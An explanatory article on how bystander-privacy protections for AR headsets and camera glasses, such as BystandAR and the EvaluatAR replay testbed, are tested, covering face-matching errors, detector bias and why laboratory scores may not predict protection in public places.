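If the software replaces each pair of pixels with its average, Maya becomes (30, 70) and Jonas becomes (80, 20). A blurred face with the values (32, 69) in a video is closer to Maya. Averaging destroys the original pixels but keeps enough information to tell the two people apart. If the gallery also contains someone whose values are 10, 50, 65 and 75, that person becomes (30, 70) too and can't be distinguished from Maya from these pixels alone. Blurring therefore protects people least when the attacker already has a short list of suspects, such as the staff of one café.

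The averaging in this example is called pixelation. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call it "non-reversible". The missing detail can't be recovered, but that doesn't rule out this kind of matching. A solid block gives the same values for every face, so there is nothing to compare.

BystandAR also has to alter the headset's depth pictures, which record the shape of a face. Removing the face would leave a hole that could disrupt AR apps, so BystandAR fills the area with the depth measured around its edges. The researchers confirmed that it did this in every frame, but the HoloLens 2 depth pictures were too coarse for existing programs to find faces in them, so they could not measure how much this step added to people's protection.

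Masking the face does not address the Hamburg authority's point about clothing. Aditya and colleagues developed I-Pic from a recognition program that originally used five parts of a picture, including the upper body, the whole body and the scene, because the combination worked better than fewer parts. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou warn that models that interpret both images and text may identify someone from clothing, body shape and surroundings. They did not test this for BLINDSPOT, and the protection rates for BystandAR, I-Pic and Cardea also cover only faces.

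Clothing also makes brief failures more serious. Suppose BystandAR hides the waiter's face in all but one clear frame of a video. Someone who recognises him in that frame can then follow him by his apron and haircut through the rest of the recording, even though his face is hidden.

The designs also differ in who or what can access the original images. I-Pic shows the photographer the unedited picture immediately but blocks sharing until it has processed the faces. It also keeps an encrypted copy so that it can restore a face if a bystander's preference arrives late and allows it. BystandAR hides faces from apps, but the headset's own software has to process the original images first. BLINDSPOT blurs the video before storing or sending it.

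## What does replaying the same scene on different headsets show?

Software that hides faces has to keep up with the people it hides, so its speed affects how well it protects them. Bukhari and colleagues checked how thoroughly the designers of 15 protections had tested usability, privacy and speed. Only three of the protections had speed measurements from more than one device.

| What the designers tested | Extensively | To a limited extent | Not at all |
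|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy protection | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The survey sets a fairly low bar for "extensively". It requires at least two devices for speed, and several distinct conditions or a labelled dataset for privacy. BystandAR gets the top mark for privacy because of its 16-person study. The survey therefore shows how broad the tests were rather than how well the protections worked in them. Designers often measured speed only on the device they had built for, such as a Nexus 5 phone for the systems PrivacyCamera and WaveOff, or HoloLens 2 for BystandAR.

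It is hard to compare two headsets fairly because people in a staged scene never behave exactly the same way twice. EvaluatAR, the test software that Bukhari and colleagues built, deals with this by recording a scene once and replaying it on each headset. They found a serious fault in BystandAR, the system they test most, even though three of the four authors also designed it and might have had some reason to go easy on it.

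### Earlier tests of privacy filters

Automatic tests of this kind began with surveillance video. In *Framework for Objective Evaluation of Privacy Filters* (2013), Korshunov, Melle and colleagues argued that asking people to judge filtered video was the most accurate method but took too long to be practical, so they used face recognition software instead.

Erdélyi, Winkler and Rinner (2017), in *Privacy protection vs. utility in visual data*, tested eight filters on six surveillance clips of 400 frames each. They trained face recognition programs on 766 unfiltered faces from the clips, then ran the programs on the same faces after filtering. The basic privacy score was the share of faces that the programs failed to name. A stricter score counted a person recognised in any one frame as recognised in every frame, because a viewer could follow that person through the rest of the video. By the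 stricter score, seven of the filters gave no protection.

The stricter rule would suit camera glasses, since one clear frame barely changes a figure like BystandAR's 98.14%. But the zeros are partly an artefact of the test. One filter painted background over every face and still scored zero. The programs had to give a name each time, and the clips contained only ten people, so a random guess had about a one in ten chance of being right. With about 77 faces per person, the chance of at least one correct guess is above 99.9% if the guesses are independent. A fairer test would let the programs answer "unknown".

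As Bukhari and colleagues point out, this earlier framework tested filters on finished recordings, without other sensor data such as gaze. But their description of it as limited to "static, offline image datasets" is too narrow, because the clips were video and the stricter score depends on linking one frame to the next. Erdélyi and colleagues also defined a score for speed but did not implement it. By contrast, the published experiments with EvaluatAR measure speed in detail but not whether anyone could still recognise the people in the video.

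More recent proposals broaden both kinds of test. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) scores filters on practicality as well as privacy and usefulness. *Toward Scalable and Controllable AR Experimentation* (2023) describes a programmable platform for AR experiments in general, with a prototype that captures and stores video.

### How EvaluatAR records and replays a scene

A replay test has five steps:

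1. A wearer watches a video on an ordinary screen. The headset records whatever data the protection needs besides the picture, such as the wearer's gaze, along with its own position relative to a QR code in the room.
2. EvaluatAR saves the data as a plain table, with the time since the start beside each entry. The researchers can copy this table to any of the headsets.
3. The wearer puts on the next headset. A virtual cube marks where their head should be, and an indicator turns from red to green when they get there. The software then stops looking for the QR code, because the search would slow the headset down.
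4. The wearer starts the replay and the video at the same moment. The protection films the screen with the headset's camera but receives the recorded gaze instead of the wearer's own.
5. EvaluatAR logs the frame rate, the position of each face and its label. A program on a computer later draws these over the original video, so that researchers can see which face the protection got wrong, and when.

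The video plays on a separate screen because playing it inside the headset would take processing power away from the protection.

Because headsets run at different speeds, EvaluatAR uses elapsed time to match the entries in the table to the video. For each frame, it supplies the latest entry recorded by that point and skips any in between. If it supplied the next entry for each new frame instead, the gaze data could fall behind the video. Suppose the table has 50 entries a second and a slow headset processes 20 frames a second. After ten seconds of video, the headset would have used only 200 entries, which cover four seconds, so it would be combining the tenth second of video with gaze from the fourth.

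Bukhari and colleagues estimate that one developer needs two to six hours to connect a new protection, plus one to two hours to check it on each headset. They put the total for three headsets at three to eight hours, but their figures add up to five to twelve. Either way, this would be far quicker than recruiting participants.

The video and the recorded data are the same for every headset, but the pictures that reach the protection differ slightly because each headset films the screen with its own camera. The researchers nevertheless describe the inputs as identical. The wearer also starts the video by hand and has to keep still. If their head is 10 centimetres too far to the left, the recorded gaze lands about 10 centimetres too far to the left on the screen, which could be enough to miss a face. The researchers discarded and repeated trials in which the logs showed a problem with the alignment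 or the replay.

Replay can supply data that a headset cannot collect. BystandAR needs to know where the wearer is looking, but the Meta Quest 3 has no eye tracking. A replay can show how fast BystandAR would run on a Quest 3, but using it there would require another way to track the wearer's gaze.

### BystandAR on three headsets

The researchers ran BystandAR on HoloLens 2, Magic Leap 2 and Quest 3. The first two have transparent displays, while the Quest 3 shows the wearer live video of the room. They set the interval between BystandAR's face detections to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They used three stock videos of one person, whose head was nearly still in one, moved gradually in another and moved rapidly in the third.

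Less frequent detection made BystandAR faster on every headset. Magic Leap 2 was always the fastest, followed by Quest 3 and then HoloLens 2. For each headset, the researchers chose the smallest detection interval beyond which the frame rate barely improved, which was 2 on Magic Leap 2, 4 on Quest 3 and 8 on HoloLens 2.

These settings affect privacy as well as comfort, because a moving face can leave its mask between detections. At 40 frames per second, a face would have to move sideways at 3 metres per second to escape its mask if the headset ran face detection on every second frame, but at only 0.75 metres per second if it ran detection on every eighth. HoloLens 2 also runs at a lower frame rate than Magic Leap 2, so the real gap should be wider. A bystander's protection would then depend partly on which headset the wearer was using. The experiment did not test this directly, because the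 researchers measured frame rates but did not count the faces that escaped their masks.

The paper reports 75 trials, but five intervals, three videos and three headsets make 45 combinations, and repeating each one equally often would give 90 or 135. Five videos would give the right total, but the paper describes only three. Taken literally, the published algorithm detects faces in every frame at interval settings of both 0 and 1, so two of the five settings may be the same. These problems probably don't change which headset was fastest, since the order was the same throughout, but readers can't tell how many runs went into each average.

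A second experiment tested what happens as more people come into view. The researchers played a video of nine scenes, with between one and twelve faces, once on each headset. BystandAR slowed most steeply on Quest 3 and less on HoloLens 2, where it was slow from the start.

The drop in frame rate as faces are added fits how BystandAR works, because it has to track and cover every face. It is also unfortunate for bystanders, since people are most likely to move around and cross paths in a crowded room. But with only one run per headset, we can't tell how much the frame rate varies between runs. If the scenes ran from the emptiest to the most crowded, a headset that slowed down as it warmed up would show the same trend. Playing the scenes in random order would separate the effect of more faces from the effect of heat. The paper's graph also omits the five-face scene, one of the nine.

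### A gesture system that ran at 5.5 to 7 frames a second

To check that EvaluatAR could also test explicit protections, Bukhari and colleagues built a gesture system modelled on Cardea. It uses the same two gestures and leaves everyone visible until they raise a palm. In every frame, it must find the faces and hands, recognise any gestures and match each hand to a nearby face.

The system overloaded HoloLens 2 and crashed so often that the researchers could not complete the test. It ran at about 7 frames a second on Magic Leap 2 and 5.5 on Quest 3.

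At 5.5 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 182 milliseconds. Someone walking past at 1.3 metres per second moves 24 centimetres in that time, more than the width of a face. The system tracks people by checking whether the boxes around their faces overlap from one frame to the next. If the boxes don't overlap, the system may treat the person as new, and new people are visible by default. The design therefore suggests that a waiter who had asked for blurring could become visible again after a single step, though the researchers did not measure this.

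To test whether the system obeyed gestures, the researchers recorded one video of a person making both gestures repeatedly and another in which a second person was also in view but made none. On each of the two headsets, they replayed each video three times with the full recognition models and three times with a compressed version, for a total of 24 trials.

Adding a second person had little effect on the frame rate but made the system less reliable at applying a gesture to the right face. With the compressed models, the pass rate for the two-person video fell to zero in one condition. Each condition had only three replays of one scripted video, so this doesn't show that the system would always fail with two people. But frame rate alone would have been misleading, because the system ran at much the same speed while it ignored or misapplied people's requests.

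The compressed models were also slower, although designers usually compress models to speed them up. Compression here means storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, instead of more precise decimals. These integers take less memory, and a processor with suitable instructions can multiply many of them at once. But the software library that runs the model also needs routines written for those instructions. Without those routines, the library may have to convert the integers to decimals, do the calculation and convert the results back.

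Bukhari and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the overhead of converting between integers and decimals when the library lacks proper integer routines. For example, if one stage of a model takes 10 milliseconds with decimals and would take 4 with integer routines, a library without those routines that spends 2 milliseconds on conversion before the stage and 2 after it brings the compressed version to 14. Their logs showed that finding faces took most of the time and that compression lengthened the slowest stages, but this does not prove that conversion caused the delay. Running the same models with a different library would be a good check.

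### When two faces cross

The most useful result came from a problem the researchers noticed during early runs with several people in view. BystandAR sometimes confused two faces when they overlapped or crossed.

BystandAR's labels depend on how long the wearer has looked at each person, so it has to match faces in a new frame to those in the old one. It checks whether a newly detected face overlaps with the stored position of an earlier one. If several stored faces overlap with the new one, it uses the first on the list, which may be the wrong person.

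The friend in the café sits still while the waiter walks past her from left to right, moving 10 centimetres between detections. The table gives their positions in centimetres from the left. The detector is sometimes off by a few centimetres.

| | Two detections ago | Last detection | New detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | 34 | 40 | 54 |
| Friend | 49 | 52 | 50 |

BystandAR now detects one face at 54 and another at 50 but cannot yet tell whose they are. Both faces are 15 centimetres wide, so each overlaps with the last position of both people. If BystandAR matches the face at 54 to the friend and the face at 50 to the waiter, it has made an identity swap. It then assigns the friend's history of being looked at to the waiter, so it treats him as a subject and her as a bystander. As a result, it covers the friend's face during her conversation with the wearer and shows the waiter's face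 if the wearer glances at him.

In their original study, Corbett and colleagues did not ask any bystander to move in front of the subject. They expected BystandAR to cover both faces until the bystander had passed, which would be inconvenient but safe. The replays showed that it could instead expose the bystander's face, and that this error could continue after the bystander had passed.

Predicting where each person will be next is an obvious remedy, but the simplest method swaps the two faces because it treats the detector's small errors as real movement. It assumes that everyone will repeat their last movement. The waiter moved from 34 to 40, so his predicted position is 46. The friend appeared to move from 49 to 52, so hers is 55. The face at 54 is then closer to the friend's predicted position, and the face at 50 is closer to the waiter's.

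A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating position and speed from imprecise measurements. It makes a prediction, compares it with the new measurement, and corrects itself by only part of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The weight *K* lies between 0 and 1 in this example. A low *K* means that the filter relies more on the movement so far, and a high *K* means that it relies more on the latest measurement. Suppose that two detections ago the filter had the waiter at 34 and moving 10 centimetres per detection, and the friend at 50 and not moving. It would have predicted 44 and 50 for the last detection, when the measurements were 40 and 52. If *K* is one quarter for both position and speed:

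- The waiter's position becomes 44 − 1 = 43 and his speed 10 − 1 = 9, so the next prediction is 52.
- The friend's position becomes 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 and her speed 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the next prediction is 51.

The face at 54 is now 2 centimetres from the position predicted for the waiter and 3 from the one predicted for the friend. The face at 50 is 1 centimetre from the friend's predicted position and 2 from the waiter's, so both people keep their own labels. A full Kalman filter also calculates the weights itself, based on how noisy the measurements are and how uncertain its predictions have become.

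Bukhari and colleagues tested the original rule and four replacements on Magic Leap 2, using three videos they had made from stock footage. They replayed each video ten times with each rule, for a total of 150 trials. A trial passed if both people had the right labels afterwards.

| Rule for matching faces | Overlapping | Slow crossing | Fast crossing | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overlapping face (original) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 of 30 |
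| Simple prediction | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 of 30 |
| Closest depth | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 of 30 |
| Kalman filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Kalman filter and depth | 10 | 2 | 10 | 22 of 30 |

The Kalman filter was the only rule that never failed. It passed all 30 times, but on only three videos, so this is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. Two plausible fixes, simple prediction and depth, did worse overall than the rule they were meant to improve. On overlapping faces alone, the depth rule raised passes from four to seven, so a designer who tested only that case might have shipped it.

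In the results table, eight of the original rule's nine failures in the crossing videos were swaps, as were all six of its failures with overlapping faces. This contradicts the paper's text, which attributes the crossing failures mainly to BystandAR losing a face and assigning it a new identity. The difference matters for privacy because BystandAR labels a new face as a bystander, so losing track of someone will often hide them, while a swap gives one person's permission to be visible to another.

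The combination of the Kalman filter and depth failed in eight of the ten slow crossings, perhaps because depth counted for 80% of the score and the filter's prediction for only 20%. When people cross slowly, their predicted positions are close together, so depth could easily decide the match. When they cross quickly, the predictions are further apart and could outweigh depth despite their lower weight. The researchers did not report trying other weights.

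Showing the people on a flat screen may also have put depth at a disadvantage. In a café, the waiter might pass half a metre behind the friend, but on the screen both faces are the same distance from the headset, and only their apparent sizes suggest that one person is further away. The poor results for depth are therefore a weak reason to reject it for real rooms. The test may also have favoured the Kalman filter, which works best when people keep moving steadily. A waiter who disappears behind the friend, stops and turns back would be harder to track.

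The table also shows that the replays were not identical. The original rule passed six of the ten slow crossings and failed four, whereas exactly the same inputs should have produced the same result every time. Small differences in the camera picture, the starting moment or the choice of frames for face detection could explain this. Replay reduces variation but does not remove it, so researchers still need to repeat each test. From a single slow crossing, they could have concluded either that the original rule worked or that it was broken.

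### What the researchers say replay leaves out

Bukhari and colleagues recommend replay as an early test, followed by studies with people once a design works reasonably well. Their reasons are mostly practical. Two actors would struggle to cross in the same way 150 times, and developers would have to call them back after every software change. With a recording, a developer can change one rule and rerun the test the same day. The researchers also make an ethical argument, that volunteers should not have to spend time in front of a camera to expose faults that a video could have revealed.

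The researchers acknowledge that a replay leaves out live social behaviour. The people on the screen can't react to the headset by turning away or asking what it is recording. The wearer's behaviour is fixed too. If BystandAR covers the friend's face by mistake, the recorded gaze continues as before. A real wearer who could see the mask might stare at it or look away, which would change BystandAR's next decision.

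Two other gaps come from these experiments, not from the method. EvaluatAR can record and replay sound, but the researchers tested only visual protections and suggest adding realistic noise, such as a crowd, in future work. Such noise would be relevant to BystandAR, which also uses the wearer's voice. The headsets also displayed no AR content during the tests. In normal use, they would also draw maps, messages or games while running the protection, so frame rates would probably be lower than reported.

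Other researchers can download EvaluatAR, which the journal's page for the paper by Bukhari and colleagues lists as "Available, Functional". They can't download all the videos, because the licence for the stock footage forbids redistribution. Another laboratory would have to get the same clips from the original sources or make its own. If it used its own clips and BystandAR failed more often, it could not easily tell whether the headset or the video was responsible.

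## Why might a good laboratory score fail to predict protection in the street?

BystandAR's score of 98.14% was a share of faces in saved frames, so it does not mean that someone who walks past a wearer in the street has a 98% chance of staying hidden. That conclusion would also assume that the study had enough independent trials, that the street has the same mix of faces and conditions as the laboratory, and that people behave the same way in both. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the researchers did everything right.

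### From frames to encounters

Suppose a protection exposes a bystander's face in 2% of frames, and an encounter lasts 300 frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames per second. If every frame is an independent chance of failure, the probability that the face is visible at least once is

1 − 0.98^300 = 99.8%

If the software instead fails in every frame for 2% of people and never fails for anyone else, the probability is 2%. The frame score is 98% in both cases. The table shows what three patterns of failure would mean for 1,000 bystanders.

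| How the misses fall | Bystanders exposed at least once | Average exposed frames for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 998 | 6 |
| In runs of ten frames | 455 | 13 |
| Always on the same people | 20 | 300 |

The real exposure rate probably falls between the extremes, because neighbouring frames look alike. For *EgoVeil* (2026), Wang and Zhang asked ten people to film their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A one-minute clip had about 1,800 frames, and software that picked out the visually distinct ones kept an average of 56. At that rate, a ten-second encounter contains about nine distinct frames. If protection had an independent 2% chance of failing in each, about 17% of bystanders would be exposed. This is a rough estimate because the software compared whole scenes, not faces.

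Errors can also cluster on particular people. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2025), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University and elsewhere filmed 39 volunteers walking towards a camera, with and without disguises, and tested whether open-source software could name them. Among the white volunteers, the hardest to identify was eight times harder than the easiest, and the researchers found no explanation in the volunteers' behaviour. In videos of undisguised white volunteers, the software also mistakenly gave one man's name 55 times and nobody else's more than 20 times.

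The same study shows that software can fail to recognise a face in many frames and still identify the person. With the best settings for the 22 undisguised white volunteers, the software gave the right name to only 62% of the faces it detected. But it then labelled each video with the most frequent name, and all 22 labels were right. A protection that lowered recognition to 62% of frames might look fairly useful, but it would have protected none of these people.

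A single exposed frame may be enough to identify someone, as Buchodi's test of NameTag with one portrait suggests. But it won't always be enough, because software often misses faces that are small, blurred or turned away, and a recognition program would struggle with them too. So if 99.8% of bystanders are visible at least once, a smaller share are identifiable. A more useful figure would be the share of encounters with at least one frame that a good recognition program can match.

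### How many trials are independent?

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If software passes *n* independent trials out of *n*, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

A protection that passes ten trials out of ten could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, and one that passes 30 out of 30 could have a rate of up to about 9.5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

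These bounds apply only to independent trials. The Kalman filter's 30 passes in the EvaluatAR experiments came from three clips, so they count as little more than three trials when used as evidence about new pairs of people crossing. Three passes out of three are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

Larger datasets have a milder version of this problem. Wang and Zhang's ten wearers recorded 366 clips, but clips from one person tend to share a home, a commute and a set of friends. A standard formula estimates how many independent clips such a collection is worth:

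*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of clips, *m* is the number per wearer, and *ρ* measures how much more alike one wearer's clips are than clips from different wearers, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (interchangeable). If *ρ* is 0.1, the 366 clips provide as much information as about 80 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, as much as about 19. Wang and Zhang dealt with part of the problem by testing their system on wearers whose clips it had not trained on. But they had only ten wearers, and the wearers, not the bystanders, decided what was private.

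The number of clips can be even more misleading when many come from the same long recording. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) presents 618 video segments cut from two continuous recordings, filmed with eye-tracking glasses at the Belvedere Museum in Vienna. One slow-moving visitor could therefore appear in many segments. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling clips, so the margins don't measure how much the results would change with another wearer or in a railway station.

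### The same detector on different footage

RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, has performed well on some head-worn video and poorly on others. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) used it to blur bystanders, and it found over 99% of the faces in a sample of 150 typical frames and over 87% in an audit of the most challenging sessions. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of 10,000 hours of video from workers wearing caps with six cameras, tested it on 1,336 faces, and it found only 25% to 30% of them.

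Both results may be right, because faces are much harder to detect in the cap footage. The fisheye lenses distort faces near the edge of the picture, and many faces are small, seen from above, or partly hidden behind tools and hands. The researchers trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of similar footage and compared the two. In the table, the lower figure in each range comes from a stricter setting that allowed one false alarm every 20 frames, and the higher figure comes from a looser one that allowed one every five.

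| Faces found | RetinaFace | Detector trained on cap footage |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 25–30% | 77–88% |
| Outer quarter of the picture | 16–18% | 71–85% |
| Smallest faces (24–32 pixels) | 1–7% | 51–70% |

Faces of 24 to 32 pixels are common in images taken in a street. On the phone that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou used to test BLINDSPOT, a face was 215 pixels tall at one metre and 23 at ten, so a face of 24 to 32 pixels would be roughly seven to nine metres away.

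An overall score depends on the mix of faces in the test. A detector might find 99% of faces that are close and facing the camera, but only 50% of those that are distant or turned away. If nine in ten faces in the laboratory are easy, the detector scores 94%. If only one in ten is easy in a busy square, the same detector scores 55%.

The cap researchers chose the strict setting for the videos they released, because false alarms would have blurred the hands and objects the dataset is meant to show. They then tracked each detected face forwards and backwards in time and blurred it in neighbouring frames where the detector had missed it. Chen and colleagues found that tracking drops out under the motion blur and obstructions typical of head-worn video, and they similarly fill gaps of up to 20 frames. Both methods should hide more people than the detection rates suggest. But they use later frames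 to repair earlier ones, which glasses can't do for a live stream without delaying it. Neither method can hide a face that the detector misses in every frame.

Software made for head-worn cameras also has weaknesses. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, first used EgoBlur, the Project Aria model, then added a second stage because EgoBlur may miss faces that are partly hidden or seen from the side. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports that EgoBlur missed many objects in car-camera footage at its default threshold, so the researchers also ran it at a lower one. An EgoBlur score is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the camera.

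The camera may matter as much as the software. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) tested how well Meta glasses and an iPhone could read text while a person walked. Mean accuracy was 0.14 for the glasses and 0.49 for the phone's main camera. The glasses achieved 43% of the phone's accuracy head-on but only 11% at an angle of 30 degrees. Walking faster mattered less than viewing angle, lowering the glasses' accuracy from 0.17 to 0.12. Reading text differs from finding faces, but these results are a reason to doubt that BLINDSPOT would work as well on glasses as it did on a phone.

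### Who is missing from the test?

Researchers who insist on consent have trouble including bystanders. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part. People in the background had not agreed, so the researchers painted over them with an image generator and checked every picture by hand. This was right, but it removed the people who most resembled bystanders.

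The people who remained in the dataset were generally close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. The researchers think this probably helps explain why, in many tasks, models did better on these images than on photographs collected from the web. The dataset includes no one under 18 or over 75, so it can't be used to test how well software finds children's faces. Even with these limits, it cost about $760,000, or $74 per published image, not counting the researchers' time.

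Skin colour, age and sex can all affect detection. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 16,256 photographs in which one annotator had labelled the faces by perceived ethnicity and sex. In three experiments that each left one ethnic group out of the training data, the detector missed about 15% of Black faces on average and about 9% of Asian, Indian and White faces. The results by sex are harder to use. The detector missed 24% of women's faces and 27% of men's, well above its rate for any ethnic group, even though the researchers say all the experiments used the same test photographs.

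Before labelling the photographs, Moussi and colleagues removed any with a badly blurred or almost hidden face, or with a face that filled less than 0.15% of the picture. This made the comparison between groups fairer but the test less like conditions in the street. By the earlier estimate of face size, a face more than about a metre and a half from a pair of 12-megapixel glasses would be too small to qualify. The comparison therefore covers someone across a café table but hardly anyone else in the café. The gap between groups could be wider or narrower for people further away.

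A difference between groups of people found with one detector does not necessarily apply to another. Xiang and colleagues divided people by pronouns, skin tone and ancestry. RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry. RetinaFace did poorly on men partly because many of them were bald.

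Face detection can work better for one group and blurring for another. *Fairly Private* (2023) measured how wide a blur had to be, relative to the face, before software stopped recognising the person. The median was 0.133 for white people and 0.109 for non-white people, perhaps because the software was trained mostly on white faces. A fixed setting of 0.12 would therefore be enough for the typical non-white person but not for the typical white person. The same product could miss more Black faces yet disguise the ones it found more effectively, and one overall score would hide both effects.

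A test may include too few people from some groups to measure how well the protection works for them. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to audit widely used face datasets on a ten-step skin-tone scale and found that none, including those built to test fairness, had a significant presence of the five darkest tones. Another audit, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), reported that even the most inclusive dataset it examined lacked children under three and people over 70. If a test includes ten people from a group and hides all of them, the upper bound of 26% on the failure rate still applies to that group, however many other people took part.

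A good average score can also hide a failure that affects only one person. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which describes a system that replaces whole bodies in video, warns that someone could remain recognisable as the only person wearing a particular colour. This barely affects the score because the test images contain many people in similar clothes, but it could expose a woman wearing the only yellow coat on a platform.

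The result also depends on how the testers try to identify people. Chen and colleagues replaced the people in 50 clips with synthetic ones, then tried to match each original person to the altered version from a later part of the same clip. Face recognition succeeded 4.9% of the time, but software that recognises people by how they walk succeeded 42.6% of the time. Testing with face recognition alone would have made the system look almost perfect.

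### When recognition moved from photographs to live video

Many studies of disguises against face recognition use computer-altered photographs or subjects who sit still in front of a camera. Petrelli and colleagues studied what happens when people walk about. They began with 14 white volunteers and three cameras: one facing them at an access gate, one above a corridor door, and one high in the corner of a hall.

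At the gate, both recognition models identified every undisguised volunteer. They did much worse in the corridor and the hall, where one of the models identified no more than 70% of undisguised volunteers. The researchers suspect that uneven spotlights in the corridor and the steep camera angle in the hall lowered the scores. Several conditions differed between the three places, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

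In this case the laboratory test overstated the danger to bystanders. If recognition often fails in a corridor, a protection that sometimes leaves a face uncovered there may expose people to less risk than its score suggests. Laboratory tests can either overstate or understate how well a protection works in the street, so lowering every score by a few points isn't a safe correction.

Three types of disguise that earlier papers had reported as effective failed when Petrelli and colleagues tried similar ones in front of a live camera. The earlier researchers had calculated their designs to exploit weaknesses in recognition software, while the Sheffield team's came from product designers who ignored how the software worked. The test was therefore not a strict replication, and the originals might have worked on live video too. But the results do show that the success of one carefully calculated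 design is little evidence that similar-looking ones will work. The Sheffield prototypes also did worse than some of the team's early mock-ups, apparently because the team had changed the designs to make them comfortable for volunteers.

Digital and live tests also gave different results about who gets mistaken for whom. An earlier study of digitally altered photographs concluded that mix-ups happen more easily within a demographic group, but the live tests found many mix-ups between groups. The earlier study had 10,000 white people but only 20 Indian people, and the Sheffield study had nine, so neither is a firm basis for a general rule.

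Small groups also make the study's main comparison less reliable. In 2023, with the best settings for each group, face recognition identified all 22 undisguised volunteers who were white, eight of the nine who were brown (89%) and seven of the eight who were black (88%), using the study's categories. Each of the two lower scores therefore reflects one missed person. The researchers chose those settings from 54 combinations after seeing the results.

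When the team ran newer models on the same videos in 2024, the best score was 100% for all three groups. The newer models also recognised people wearing several of the disguises. For one disguise, the best result for white volunteers rose from 33% to 90%. Since the videos were the same, the software must account for the change. A protection that passes a laboratory test against this year's recognition software may fail against next year's, and others may later use the newer software to search videos uploaded this year.

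Results from street trials are easy to misread. Petrelli and colleagues cite the share of matches that were correct in a British police trial from 2018 (eight of 42, or 19%) and the share of known participants who were correctly identified in a London trial from 2022 (89%, on a sunny day). They describe the later result as an impressive improvement, but these are different measures, and one system could score 19% on the first and 89% on the second at the same time.

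### People who know about the camera

The Sheffield volunteers read an information sheet, signed a consent form and had their portrait taken. They then walked a set route towards the camera repeatedly, in a series of disguises. The researchers asked them to move naturally, and perhaps they did, but none of them was late for a train, looking at a phone or trying to avoid the camera, as people in the street might be.

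A good laboratory score is less likely to predict protection in the street when the protection needs bystanders to act. A volunteer who has just learned a gesture knows that there is a camera, where it is and what to do. In a street, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can miss the recording light because they are distracted or facing away, and a laboratory score for gesture recognition does not count them.

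People who notice the light may turn away, and the blurring software may be worse at detecting faces from the side. Suppose it misses 2% of faces seen from the front and 20% of those seen from the side. If a fifth of passers-by are side-on, it misses 5.6% of faces. If a brighter light makes more people turn away, so that half are side-on, it misses 11%. The people who turn away may still be better off, because a face is harder to recognise from the side. But researchers who tested the light and the blurring separately would not discover that one affected the other.

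Wearers also behave differently in studies. Wang and Zhang let participants film whenever they would naturally use the glasses, which is more realistic than a script. But they also asked for at least 30 clips, as varied as possible, and participants later went through the recordings with a researcher in the room. People who secretly film strangers are unlikely to take part in such a study.

This problem is hard to avoid because asking people for consent beforehand tells them about the camera. The webcam experiment avoided it by hiding its purpose and asking permission afterwards, but its participants, unlike passers-by, had agreed to take part in some study.

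### What controlled tests can still prove

Laboratory tests still have an advantage over watching people in the street, where many things change at once and it is often impossible to tell which of them caused a failure. If software misses dark-skinned customers in a café more often than others, the cause could be how the detector was trained, or that those customers were sitting in a dim corner behind a pillar.

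In Xiang and colleagues' dataset, for example, software that detects whole people did better on darker skin, although it did better on lighter skin in another dataset. Detailed records of each picture let them look separately at images in which most of the body was visible. In those images, the differences by skin tone were no longer statistically significant for the detector they checked this way. Hidden body parts probably explained most of the gap, so a developer who only added more dark-skinned people to the training data might have addressed the wrong cause.

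A controlled test also lets researchers produce rare events on demand. In a café, they might wait all afternoon for the kind of crossing that made BystandAR swap two people's identities in the replays by Bukhari and colleagues.

A failure in the laboratory is usually more informative than a pass, because a pass covers only the conditions tested, while one genuine failure proves that the software can fail. If it misses a still, well-lit face two metres away, its makers have something to fix before they film any strangers. The exception is a failure caused by the test itself. In the EvaluatAR experiments, for example, the flat screen may have caused failures involving depth information.

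Laboratory scores can help to predict results elsewhere if researchers report them separately for each condition. The imaginary detector that found 99% of easy faces and 50% of hard ones scored 94% in one place and 55% in another. Someone who knew those two rates could estimate the detector's score in a third place just by counting the easy and hard faces there. The estimate would be wrong if the rates changed, for instance because the hard faces in the new place were also in the dark. This method also wouldn't work for people whom the laboratory never tested, such as children.

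## What happens when the study moves into a public place?

Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026), in *Why Do You Know That About Me?*, studied 54 participants in a café, a livelier setting than a laboratory, using ordinary-looking glasses and working face recognition. They wanted to learn how people feel and behave when some of those in a room can read about the others without asking, and did not test a protection. Theirs is probably the most lifelike study of face recognition on glasses so far, but they still had to keep many laboratory conditions.

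### Ten minutes in a café

Participants came twice. On the first visit, which took five minutes, the researchers filmed two one-minute videos of each person's face from different angles and in different light, with and without the glasses. They extracted three frames a second, or about 360 pictures per person, and used most of them to train the recognition model. They also ran each participant's photograph through PimEyes and wrote a short description from the results.

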